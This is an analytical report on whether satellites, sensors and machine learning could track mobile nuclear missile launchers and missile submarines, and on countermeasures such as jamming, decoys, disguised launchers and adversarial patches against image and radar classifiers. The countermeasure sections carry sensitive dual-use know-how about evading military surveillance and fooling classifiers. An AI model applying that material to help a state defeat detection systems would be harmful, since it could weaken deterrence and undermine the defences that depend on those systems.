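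In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated how often different satellite constellations would detect launchers, modelled the searcher's uncertainty about their locations, and planned nuclear strikes to cover that uncertainty. MacDonald did this for one adversary of equal strength and one weaker. Tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars. The Congressional Budget Office's figures imply a cost not far from this. If development costs stay fixed and all other costs grow with the number of satellites, 50 of the satellites it considered would cost roughly $140 billion to $200 billion in 2007 dollars.

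MacDonald found that even a system of this size was vulnerable to cheap countermeasures, some already available, and concluded that space radar was unlikely to pose a meaningful threat to mobile missiles. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) went further, arguing that simple changes in how crews operate their launchers are enough to make them survivable today. It argued that earlier studies had made tracking look too easy by assuming that crews would operate the launchers badly.

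Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, are more optimistic that mobile missiles can be found. They used geospatial models, with North Korea as a case study, and do not rely on satellites alone. Their summary in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* also lists drones, autonomous ground sensors and faster data processing among the improvements since the 1991 Gulf War, but concedes that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". According to the proposal that the Stanton Foundation published, they overestimate radar because they did not account for the limits of its different modes, and the debate has played down gaps of tens of minutes.

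How well satellites can track mobile missiles depends heavily on the size of the country. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, and nine of the Congressional Budget Office's satellites could have imaged an area five times that size every day. Russia is about 140 times as large as North Korea, so a constellation that tracked North Korean launchers well could leave Russian ones unwatched for long periods.

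### The Cold War record

These estimates mostly concern radar satellites, and Long and Green think this gives a misleading picture of how the United States searches for missiles. They object that Li left out intercepted communications, stealthy drones and sensors on the ground. They believe American intelligence on mobile missiles has long been better than most outside experts think.

In July 1985, the same year the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a US presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. The standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles, according to a declassified history of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

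An SS-25 launcher travelled with a mobile command post, a support vehicle with a field kitchen, a fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle, and the crews had reasons to use the radio. American satellites could probably locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, which was too imprecise for tracking, but over months this could have helped to show where the launchers tended to go. Reading the messages would have been much more useful. If a crew reported its location in code, and analysts had already worked out which clearing the code stood for, they would have known exactly where the launcher was. Long and Green cite evidence that the NSA had broken several important Soviet codes by the late 1970s.

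The United States also tried to shorten the time between sighting a launcher and striking it. The Air Force studied ways to give its silo missiles new targets quickly, and a 1988 analysis found that it could redirect ten of them in just under 12 minutes. The United States ran a secret programme to build a stealthy drone that could watch the launchers continuously, but it was extremely expensive, and the government cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

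It is hard to say how well the tracking worked. Censors have blacked out the two pages on mobile missiles in the NSA history. The best public evidence of success concerns the SS-24, which moved by rail, and part of it comes from a Russian officer citing Western press reports. Long and Green infer that the same methods would have worked against the SS-25. They do not say whether an American first strike could have succeeded. The 50 to 75 per cent was a goal, and meeting it would still have left between a quarter and half of the missiles.

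Long and Green have a better argument from the history of fixed targets. In the 1950s, the US Air Force already knew where many Soviet bomber bases were, partly because American interrogators had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Most analysts at RAND, despite their expertise, believed that the United States could not find the bases, because they did not know about the secret programmes. People who use published radar designs to estimate the cost of tracking launchers could be wrong for the same reason.

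The United States has acquired several of the tools it lacked in the 1980s. The RQ-170, a stealthy drone that became public in 2009, flew over Iran and Pakistan undetected, though one crashed in Iran in 2011. Ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks can detect vehicles by sound, vibration, heat and magnetism. Placed on the road outside a garrison, they could report every departure in any weather. Another system combines signals intercepted from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a transmitter in real time. But a drone over Russia or China would have to avoid much stronger air defences, and somebody would have to plant the ground sensors deep inside a hostile country.

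Much of this depends on launcher crews using the radio and following familiar routes. A state could order its crews to keep silent and rely on landlines or couriers, but this would slow orders and restrict where the crews could go. It could also let commanders in the field decide when to launch, which governments have been very reluctant to do. Nuclear forces therefore find it harder to go silent than conventional ones, which is one reason to think intercepts will remain useful.

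### Cheaper radar satellites

Early cost estimates for space radar have been far too low in the past. In 1998 the Pentagon began Discoverer II, a programme to develop 24 radar satellites at about $100 million each. Li reports that a large system was expected to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years. Congress ended the programme in 2000 because it did not trust the cost and schedule estimates. By 2007 the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a slightly smaller constellation was at least six times the earlier figure.

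Small commercial satellites now seem to offer a way to avoid this cost. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million each and can distinguish details as small as 25 centimetres. At least four other companies plan constellations at less than $15 million per satellite. The Congressional Budget Office's 21 satellites would have cost $1.0 billion to $1.3 billion each to buy and launch.

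However, each small satellite covers about a hundredth as much ground as a large one, because its transmitter power multiplied by its antenna area is about a hundred times smaller. Matching the coverage of one large satellite would take 100 small ones, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Even allowing for inflation since 2007, the cost of imaging a square kilometre has fallen much less than the cost of a satellite.

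One big advantage of using many small satellites is that one is nearly always in view. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface. But a satellite can have a launcher in view without photographing it. By the same ratio, 1,000 small satellites would image about 600,000 square kilometres a day around North Korea at one-metre resolution, enough to cover the country five times. In the roughly five hours between images, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere in an area larger than North Korea.

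The searcher could image much less ground by looking only where known launchers might have gone. Suppose North Korea had 100 launchers and the United States knew where they all were. Checking the 68 square kilometres around each one every 7 minutes would mean imaging about 1.4 million square kilometres a day, compared with 25 million for the whole country at the same rate. About 2,300 small satellites could do this and would cost $12 billion to $23 billion to build. This rough calculation leaves out operating costs, but it suggests that cheap radar could make the estimate of a few hundred billion dollars obsolete, at least for a small country.

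It also assumes that the software always recognises the right vehicle among dozens of similar ones, and that no launcher goes under cover. Once the searcher loses a launcher, the area to search starts growing again. Synthetic aperture radar also images stationary objects best. Following a moving launcher requires moving-target radar, which works much less well with a small antenna. The Congressional Budget Office found that even antennas of 40 square metres would need nearly ideal signal processing to detect vehicles slower than about 32 kilometres an hour.

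That limit may be less firm than it looked in 2007. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite, with an antenna half that size, has used new algorithms to detect passenger vehicles moving at only 8 kilometres an hour. Communications have improved even more. The office worried that sending moving-target data to the ground could take 40 minutes to three hours over the relay satellites of the time, because a detailed scan of a wide area produced 18 gigabits a second. A single Starlink satellite can handle 20 gigabits a second and costs about $250,000.

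Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting, while the US Space Development Agency has begun building constellations of small satellites. By 2026 the US Space Force was also planning radar satellites to track aircraft and cruise missiles from low orbit. Aircraft move much faster than missile launchers on the ground, so their radar echoes are easier to separate from the ground's. A radar that could follow a cruise missile might still lose a launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour.

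The Cipher Brief, a security news site, already describes the combination of radar, optical satellites and AI as capable of "constant almost real-time global surveillance". This may fairly describe how quickly an armed force can now get a picture of a place it has chosen. But to track mobile missiles, it would need a new picture every few minutes of everywhere each launcher could have gone.

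## Searching for missile submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely and lets light through only a short distance, so the satellites that photograph launchers cannot follow a submarine on patrol. They can photograph one in port or on the surface, so a state should assume that its rival knows when one of its submarines has sailed. Once the submarine dives, searchers must rely on much weaker signals, most of which fade within a few kilometres.

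### What a submarine gives away

Sound carries further underwater than the other signals used to find submarines. Passive sonar listens for the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it works even against a very quiet submarine. But the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives it time to avoid the searcher.

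The range of passive sonar depends heavily on the submarine's speed. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) quotes a Chinese navy study that calculated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage between Japanese islands. A long array of microphones on the seabed would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres and a slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres. An array towed behind a ship would detect a fast submarine at 3 to 49 kilometres and a slow one at 1 to 6 kilometres. The ranges for slow submarines matter more because a missile submarine on patrol does not need to travel fast.

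These ranges are wide because conditions in the sea vary so much. East of China's Hainan Island, a small change in direction can change how much sound is lost by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in power. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ a hundredfold between winter and summer. Stefanick notes that such variations can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work on quieter submarines have.

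A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Speed and depth do not change the distortion, but it falls with the cube of distance, so it is eight times weaker at twice the range. Stefanick puts the usual limit of detection at about 1,000 metres, and Fetter and Sankaran put it at a few hundred for a submarine with reduced magnetism. Quantum sensors could be 1,000 times more sensitive, but because of the cube law they would reach only ten times as far. At the theoretical limit of sensitivity, the range might be 10 kilometres. Natural fluctuations in the Earth's field are many orders of magnitude larger than the signals such a sensor can measure, so separating the two would be difficult.

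A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake, which can spread to the surface and alter the waves enough to show up in a radar image. The effect shrinks quickly as the boat slows or dives deeper, and strong wind hides it. American and Soviet researchers studied this effect extensively from the 1970s. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect a slow, deep submarine without many false alarms.

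Lasers can penetrate the upper layers of clear water but not cloud, which covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick estimated that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times while passing over it. Any other object ten metres across would look much the same.

| Signal | Possible detection range | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
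| Sound, seabed array | 50–90 km if fast, 5–63 km if slow | Low speed, quiet machinery, background noise |
| Sound, towed array | 3–49 km if fast, 1–6 km if slow | The same |
| Magnetic field | Up to about 1 km; perhaps 10 km with an ideal quantum sensor | Distance, treatment of the hull |
| Gravity | A few hundred metres at best | Distance |
| Electric field | Tens of metres | Distance |
| Surface wake | No dependable range | Low speed, depth, wind |

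### What machine learning adds

Sonar software has to decide repeatedly whether a sound comes from a submarine or from the sea. Stefanick writes that searching a large area can involve millions of these decisions an hour. As in the search for launchers, even a tiny false-alarm rate would then overwhelm the operators, so they have to make the software less sensitive, which causes it to miss submarines whose sound is faint.

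A neural network trained on underwater recordings can learn to pick out patterns in the noise that older programs miss. With enough data, such networks do better than conventional classifiers at particular tasks, and the most successful ones also use the physics of how sound travels through the ocean. Their performance still declines as the signal gets weaker relative to the background noise. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. Sanchez expects the gains to be gradual.

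Combining data from several sensors is difficult at sea. Software links detections into a track when they fit the way a submarine moves, but false detections can also form convincing tracks. Past a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power. Software can find fainter submarines if it receives the raw data from every sensor, instead of short reports of possible detections. But that requires fast, reliable links between the sensors, which are difficult to provide under water and which an enemy could attack.

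The sensors also have to be in range of the submarine at the same time. A magnetic detector with a range of one kilometre can't help confirm a faint sonar contact 30 kilometres away until an aircraft carries it there.

Machine learning can also help plan the search. A searcher who sweeps the whole area once will find a boat that stays still, but a moving boat may slip into water the searcher has already covered. For a boat moving at random, the chance of finding it within time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time needed to sweep the area once. Reaching 95 per cent takes three times as long as one sweep, and reaching 99 per cent takes 4.6 times as long. Software can shorten the search by predicting where sound will carry well and where submarines are likely to go. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort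 to collect ocean data and train programs by trial and error to track targets better than people can.

The fourth use is steering uncrewed underwater vehicles. A vehicle far from base has to handle reefs, fishing nets and currents by itself. Better AI should help a great deal with that, but it helps much less with the vehicle's limited energy supply. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large vehicle with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. It would run out of power in less than two weeks, far too soon to follow a missile submarine for a whole patrol.

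### The arithmetic of the open ocean

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, more than four-fifths of the world's ocean, and stay within range of targets in Russia, according to Fetter and Sankaran. They imagined a reliable quantum sensor with a range of five kilometres, much better than anything in use. An aircraft carrying it at 120 kilometres an hour would sweep a strip ten kilometres wide and cover 28,800 square kilometres a day. Scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times, or 100,000 underwater vehicles moving at a tenth of the speed. The first number is comparable to all the commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, and the second to all the ships at sea.

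The figure of 300 million square kilometres is an upper limit, since submarines need not use all the water open to them. Stefanick gives an area of tens of millions of square kilometres. Searching 30 million would take about 1,000 aircraft or 10,000 underwater vehicles, which is still a huge force but a conceivable one.

A daily scan would not be enough to track a submarine, however. Moving at only 5 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of 45,000 square kilometres a day later. Tracking it would require trailing it continuously, and Stefanick calculated how many underwater vehicles this would take if they had to hand over to one another as their power ran low. If they could signal over ten kilometres, which Stefanick considers generous for vehicles trying to stay hidden, they could be spaced ten kilometres apart, and covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000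 of them. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce that number, because it depends on how far the vehicles can communicate.

Seabed microphones can cover much more water than a magnetic sensor, but they locate submarines less precisely. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, reports that the American SOSUS network at its peak could locate a submarine only to within a radius of about 97 kilometres. That circle covers nearly 30,000 square kilometres, roughly what one of Fetter and Sankaran's imagined aircraft could scan in a day. The navy therefore had to send patrol aircraft to finish the search with floating microphones and, at close range, magnetic detectors.

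### Straits and ports

A searcher who knows a submarine must pass through a strait can wait for it there. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so one row of 25 sensors, each with a range of five kilometres, would reach across it. Real sensors would miss some submarines, so a navy would want several rows, but it would still need far fewer than 100,000 sensors. Fetter and Sankaran think quantum magnetic sensors might be useful in such a strait against submarines too quiet for sonar.

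A sensor in a strait detects a submarine only as it passes. After that the submarine is in open water, and the area to search grows with time. A navy that never sends its submarines through the strait does not expose them to the sensor at all.

Following a missile submarine from port avoids having to search for it. An attack submarine, which is built to hunt ships and other submarines, waits outside the base and then follows the missile submarine for the whole patrol. This is difficult because passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. To work out the distance, the follower has to manoeuvre, which means moving faster than its target while staying quiet enough that the crew ahead never notices it. Fetter and Sankaran think an uncrewed vehicle would need nuclear power to do this, because nothing else could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. Stefanick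 adds that such a vehicle would cost about as much as an attack submarine.

The United States successfully tracked Soviet missile submarines for part of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and those heading for the Atlantic had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American attack submarines could follow them for long periods. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He said that whenever a Soviet missile submarine was at sea, an American submarine was following it.

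This testimony comes from one senior officer and covers the boats the navy knew about. It still shows that a navy can hold much of an enemy's submarine force at risk, and that the United States could do so without modern AI. It relied instead on a large fleet of quieter attack submarines, which numbered 96 in 1985.

The advantage did not last. By the 1970s the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to meet Western boats on the routes to the open sea. It later kept its missile submarines in defended waters near home, known as bastions, and built quieter submarines. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the same acoustic advantage over Russia or China.

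### Whose submarines are most exposed

Cote (2019) argued in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American boats are probably the quietest in the world, and they sail directly into two large oceans. Quiet submarines can be so hard to detect that they run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

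Russian and Chinese missile submarines leave from bases close to American allies, and China's have to pass through straits to reach the open Pacific. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged China's Jin-class missile submarines easier to detect than Russia's Akula-class attack submarines. Chinese sources describe later versions as quieter, and Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones.

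Stefanick calculated how long it would take to find five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres, using assumptions that favour the hunter. The United States sends ten attack submarines, each of which detects everything within ten kilometres and raises no false alarms. The searchers know which fifth of the bastion each missile submarine is in, and nobody tries to stop them. Sweeping the bastion once would take 63 days. If the missile submarines are moving, the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180 days.

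The United States had only about 50 attack submarines in 2022, and in a war it would need them for many other tasks. Sending ten against Russia and ten against China would occupy two-fifths of them. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, argued before Congress in 2018 that the navy must follow every Chinese missile submarine from the moment it leaves on patrol. He said the boats were no longer loud enough for the navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

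The number of boats at sea matters too. An enemy needs at least five followers to track five boats, and any boat it loses could still retaliate. Britain usually has only one boat on patrol, so an enemy has only one to find, though a quiet boat in the Atlantic may still be harder to follow than several noisy ones in a confined sea.

### Recent Chinese claims

The most dramatic recent claim comes from a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, which reported in August 2025 that only one submarine in 20 would escape its AI system. According to *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* (Chen 2025), the system combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness. It then directs the hunt as conditions change, instead of following a fixed search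 pattern.

Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* reports that that figure comes from simulations. A simulation can show that one search plan beats another, but its result depends on the programmers' assumptions about the sensors' range and the submarine's behaviour. Helicopters also have short ranges, so the system seems best suited to an area where a navy already suspects a submarine. The German broadcaster DW suggested that the study might be best understood as psychological warfare. Even if the 5 per cent figure were right, a navy hunting ten missile submarines could easily miss one, just as an attacker hunting ten launchers could.

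Researchers from the Chinese navy and a state shipbuilder reported in April 2025 that AI could distinguish real submarines from decoys 92 per cent of the time, according to The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025). It is unclear whether they tested the system in simulation or on sounds recorded at sea. The system is meant for a torpedo, which a navy fires after finding its target.

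China has also tested equipment at sea. The War Zone's *China tested an AI-controlled submarine-hunting underwater drone a decade ago* describes partly declassified research at Harbin Engineering University on an underwater vehicle meant to recognise, follow and attack a submarine without human instruction. The test may have taken place in the Taiwan Strait in 2010. In September 2025 the Chinese navy was testing two uncrewed submarines off Hainan, according to CSIS's *Building Undersea Power*, and later that year China exhibited an uncrewed aircraft designed to hunt submarines.

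The more important development may be the sensor network that these machines could join. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer system, from the seabed to space, that China is building in the western Pacific. In exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks and data on sea conditions in real time. This tested their communications, but sharing a track is useful only once someone has detected the submarine. Stefanick expects such networks to be more useful for protecting China's own missile submarines, by exposing the American submarines that come to hunt them, than for finding American missile submarines in distant oceans.

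### Will the oceans become transparent?

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case that the oceans will become transparent in *Transparent Oceans?*, published by the Australian National University. They reasoned from first principles about new detection technologies, and warned in their subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". *Fluid Foundations* adds that much of the progress comes from civilian science. Researchers are placing many instruments in the sea to study the climate, and a navy could use the data without paying for all of it. David Stupples, whose argument Asia Times summarises, expects AI to combine data from many sources and learn to predict what submarines will do.

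In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave reasons to doubt that an attacker could find all of a country's missile submarines. Winter-Levy stressed that the ocean is vast and noisy, that submarines are getting quieter, and that other states will respond to any new sensor. An attacker would also have to find every boat at the same moment, because one survivor could carry enough warheads to make victory meaningless. Winter-Levy recommends Stefanick's article and uses much of the same evidence, so these points do not independently confirm Stefanick's.

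Part of the disagreement is about timing. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez considers a threat highly unlikely in the coming decades. Neither forecast rules out a more distant change. The two sides also differ over whether many weak signals can add up to a strong one. This can work where several sensors cover the same water and their errors are unrelated. Most of the open ocean has too few sensors for this, and better software can make up for only a little of the shortage. For the next decade or two, the sceptics have the better argument about quiet boats in the open ocean, but their case is weaker for noisy boats that have to leave port through waters an enemy can watch.

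Forecasts of a breakthrough also have a poor record. In 1993, US government auditors complained of "unsubstantiated allegations about likely future breakthroughs" in Soviet submarine detection (quoted in Defense One, 2020). Supporters of land-based missiles have often used such warnings to argue for their programmes.

Submarines may be easier to find than public sources suggest. The Pentagon reviewed Stefanick's article before publication, so the article would not reveal a classified detection method even if one existed. Winter-Levy also concedes that AI might invent a new way of finding submarines, and that a state could gain a temporary advantage before its rivals adapted. Winter-Levy dates the American advantage over Soviet submarines from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s.

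## How hiding and deception answer better detection

Most estimates of how well sensors can find launchers assume that the crews do little more than move and take cover. As Lin (2025) points out in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, it is hard to believe that a nuclear-armed state would do nothing while its missiles became easy to find. Air forces answered radar with jammers and clouds of metal strips, and missile designers answered missile defences with multiple warheads and decoys. To prevent a strike, a countermeasure has to break only one of the steps between detecting a launcher and hitting it.

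### Blocking the view

Jamming stops a radar from collecting useful data. The radar's pulse weakens on the way to the target and its echo weakens on the way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance. A jammer's signal makes the trip only once, so it falls with the square of distance. A fairly weak transmitter on the ground can therefore drown out the echoes that reach a satellite. But the searcher can infer from the interference that something nearby is worth hiding, so a state would also have to jam many empty places.

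Other transmitters can send back false echoes, which make nonexistent objects appear in the radar image. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues note in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that false echoes could deceive human analysts as well as software, though the transmitter would need to know the satellite's position very accurately. Such methods fit MacDonald's conclusion that cheap countermeasures could defeat even a large radar constellation.

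A state could also attack the satellites. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Russian and Chinese analysts have described plans to degrade America's ability to track mobile targets. Attacks would work best against a few large satellites. One rocket can already carry 60 Starlink satellites, so the owner of a large constellation could replace its losses fairly quickly.

Satellites cannot see a launcher in a tunnel inside a mountain. But the launcher usually has to come out to fire, so an adversary can watch the entrances and try to collapse them. Extra entrances make both tasks harder but add to construction costs. As satellite constellations grow and the gaps between passes shrink, states will probably come to rely more on tunnels than on moving launchers during those gaps.

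Crews that have to communicate can make signals intelligence harder by sending very short bursts, hopping between frequencies or using lasers. A state can also send many false messages. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be simple and cheap to deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, with generative AI producing the traffic. A force of 50 launchers with 200 decoys each would give the searcher 10,000 extra transmitters to check. The searcher could rule out those with no vehicle nearby, but only after a satellite had imaged each location.

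Crude tricks can work well against software that analyses intercepted speech. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a program identified the speakers in Mandarin recordings 82 per cent of the time. Adding carefully calculated static, too faint for listeners to notice, reduced its accuracy to 70 per cent. Lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent, and even a cut of a tenth, which listeners did not notice, seriously reduced accuracy.

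### Decoys and disguised launchers

The obvious decoy is a dummy launcher. It has to resemble a real one on every sensor, and an inflatable that looks real on camera may have the wrong radar echo or no engine heat. Even perfect dummies only add targets. If a state with 100 launchers builds 900 dummies, an attacker who finds them all has 1,000 targets, and the United States has enough deployed warheads to strike every one.

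Making real launchers look like ordinary lorries, which Fetter and Sankaran call anti-simulation, can work much better than building dummies. If 100 launchers look like any of 300,000 lorries, no arsenal is large enough to strike every possible target, and the state did not have to build the other lorries. Disguise also causes a worse kind of error for analysts, because a well-disguised launcher never reaches their list of suspected launchers, while a dummy does and can be rechecked.

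The Soviet Union developed such a weapon in the 1980s, a small intercontinental missile called Kuryer ("Courier"). Military Review's *Project of a mobile ground-based missile system "Courier"* describes a version that fitted inside a standard cargo container or semi-trailer pulled by an ordinary MAZ-6422 lorry. The whole vehicle weighed about as much as a loaded commercial lorry, and Fetter and Sankaran believe that nobody could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of commercial lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite images. The missile was ready for flight tests when the Soviet leadership cancelled it on 6 October 1991, according to *RSS-40 Kuryer*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

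Nobody therefore knows how well the disguise would have worked in service. It required an unusually small missile, since a launcher as heavy as the SS-25's could hardly pass for a semi-trailer. The lorry would also have had to travel without the usual convoy, or the whole convoy would have needed a disguise. Many governments would hesitate to send a nuclear missile down a public road so lightly guarded. A leaked list of number plates could have exposed the whole fleet, and an enemy that knew of the programme might have treated any lorry as a target.

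### Adversarial examples

A state can also try to fool the classifier with an adversarial example, an input with small, calculated changes that make a machine-learning program err. The calculation resembles training, except that the attacker leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the pixels, in whatever direction increases the error. The simplest version is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where x is the original image, L is the classifier's error, ∇ₓL measures how the error responds to each pixel, and ε is the size of the change. Each change can be too small to notice, but an image has thousands of pixels and all the changes push the error upwards. In one well-known case, researchers printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that made a vision program label it a rifle.

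This calculation requires the network's weights, which an armed force would keep secret. An attacker without them can train a substitute on the same task and design the changes to fool the substitute. These changes often fool the original network too, because networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar patterns. Fetter and Sankaran report that the changes can fool even quite different kinds of program, such as decision trees.

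Zhang and colleagues measured how much secrecy helps, using a simple network and a standard collection of small photographs. The network classified 73 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
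| None of these | 18% |

Keeping everything secret therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy rose by only two more points.

These attacks altered images inside a computer. A launcher crew cannot do that to an enemy's satellite pictures, and if its government could break into the enemy's network, it could do more damage in other ways. Loss suggests corrupting the training data as one example. The crew would have to put a pattern on the vehicle that still worked despite printing, dirt, sunlight and the distance to the sensor.

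### Tests from the air

The RAND team tried this with a Jeep in the California desert, filming it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). When the researchers had inserted the patterns digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns confused the software at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". They acknowledged that they had tested only a few conditions, judged some results by eye and had not used the best models available.

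Even if a camouflage pattern fooled the detector in 99 video frames out of 100, the detector would still spot the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. This is a serious weakness against drones, but less of one against a satellite that takes a single picture as it passes.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put a printed sheet of about one square metre on a car's roof and reduced a detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. Strips laid around the car worked better than the roof sheet in digital tests but worse outdoors. The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the detector, an older model called YOLOv3.

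Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their adversarial decals to colours their printer could produce. Simulation predicted a success rate of about 12 per cent. They detected no effect from the printed decals, although the test could not rule out a rate as high as 13 per cent. They also found that much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object of that size on the roof, so a plain sheet might have done nearly as well.

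Resolution is likely to be a much bigger problem from orbit. The decals were designed for images at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, where a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image at half-metre resolution, it would be four pixels wide, which leaves almost no room for a pattern.

Covering the whole vehicle gives the attacker more space. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 model car fooled three families of vision model between 66 and 73 per cent of the time. However, a camera near a model car captures fine detail, whereas a real launcher 18 metres long and 3 metres wide would fill only about 200 pixels at half-metre resolution.

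The usual tool against radar is a corner reflector, a piece of angled metal that sends the pulse straight back and appears as a bright spot. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that four reflectors could fool one radar classifier 69 per cent of the time, but only in simulation and with full knowledge of the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a reflector on each vehicle, their detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. It recovered to 56 per cent after they retrained the detector on images with reflectors. The bright spots could also attract an analyst's attention.

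The main defence against adversarial attacks is to generate adversarial examples and include them in the training data. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this as particularly effective for radar classifiers, but it often requires a larger network, which is a problem on a drone or satellite with little computing power. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), camouflage for cars still fooled a detector 76 per cent of the time after such training. Some classifiers also look more robust than they are. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that radar classifiers can withstand attacks on the target because they rely too much on the background, which is a serious flaw in software that has to find launchers in new places.

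Neither side has a general solution. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 study in which researchers broke 13 recently proposed defences, but no attack works against every defence either. For now, a state with launchers to hide would probably gain more from nets, sheds and tarpaulins. These do not depend on the details of the enemy's software and also work against human analysts.

### Countermeasures kept for wartime

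A state does not have to show its best countermeasures in peacetime. Fetter and Sankaran argue that if it leaves them out of its exercises, an enemy cannot be confident that its own detection software would work in a war.

Suppose American analysts had located every known North Korean launcher every day for a year, but saw a one-in-five chance that North Korea had a secret way to hide half of them. Another year of perfect tracking would not reduce that chance, because North Korea would not yet be using the method. Better sensors of the same kind might not help either, since one successful trick could hide many launchers at once. To find out whether the method existed, the analysts would need a spy or an intercepted document. Their tracking record would also leave out any launchers they didn't know about.

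Secrecy can also hurt the state that is hiding its missiles. An enemy that doesn't know about a countermeasure may believe that its first strike will succeed. If it then attacks, the missiles survive but deterrence has failed. A state may therefore do best to let its enemies know that it has ways to hide its missiles, while keeping the details secret.

The hider cannot fully test its methods either. Lin argues that the hider still has the advantage, because it knows its own weapons better than the enemy does and can stage mock searches for them. But those searches use the hider's own sensors, which may be worse than the enemy's, so a disguise that fools North Korean sensors, for example, might not fool American ones.

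### Why hiding can fail

Hiding a large force for weeks is expensive and tiring. Loss notes that mobile missiles demand a lot from their crews and produce conspicuous signs when they go on alert. Dummies also need crews to move them, because dummies that stay still will stand out.

Crews make mistakes, such as parking with part of the vehicle in view or switching on a telephone. If each of 100 crews has a 1 per cent chance of revealing its position on any day, about 26 of them will do so at least once in a month. However, these mistakes will happen on different days, and a crew that notices its mistake can move. Such mistakes would therefore be more useful to an attacker trying to limit damage than to one attempting a disarming strike.

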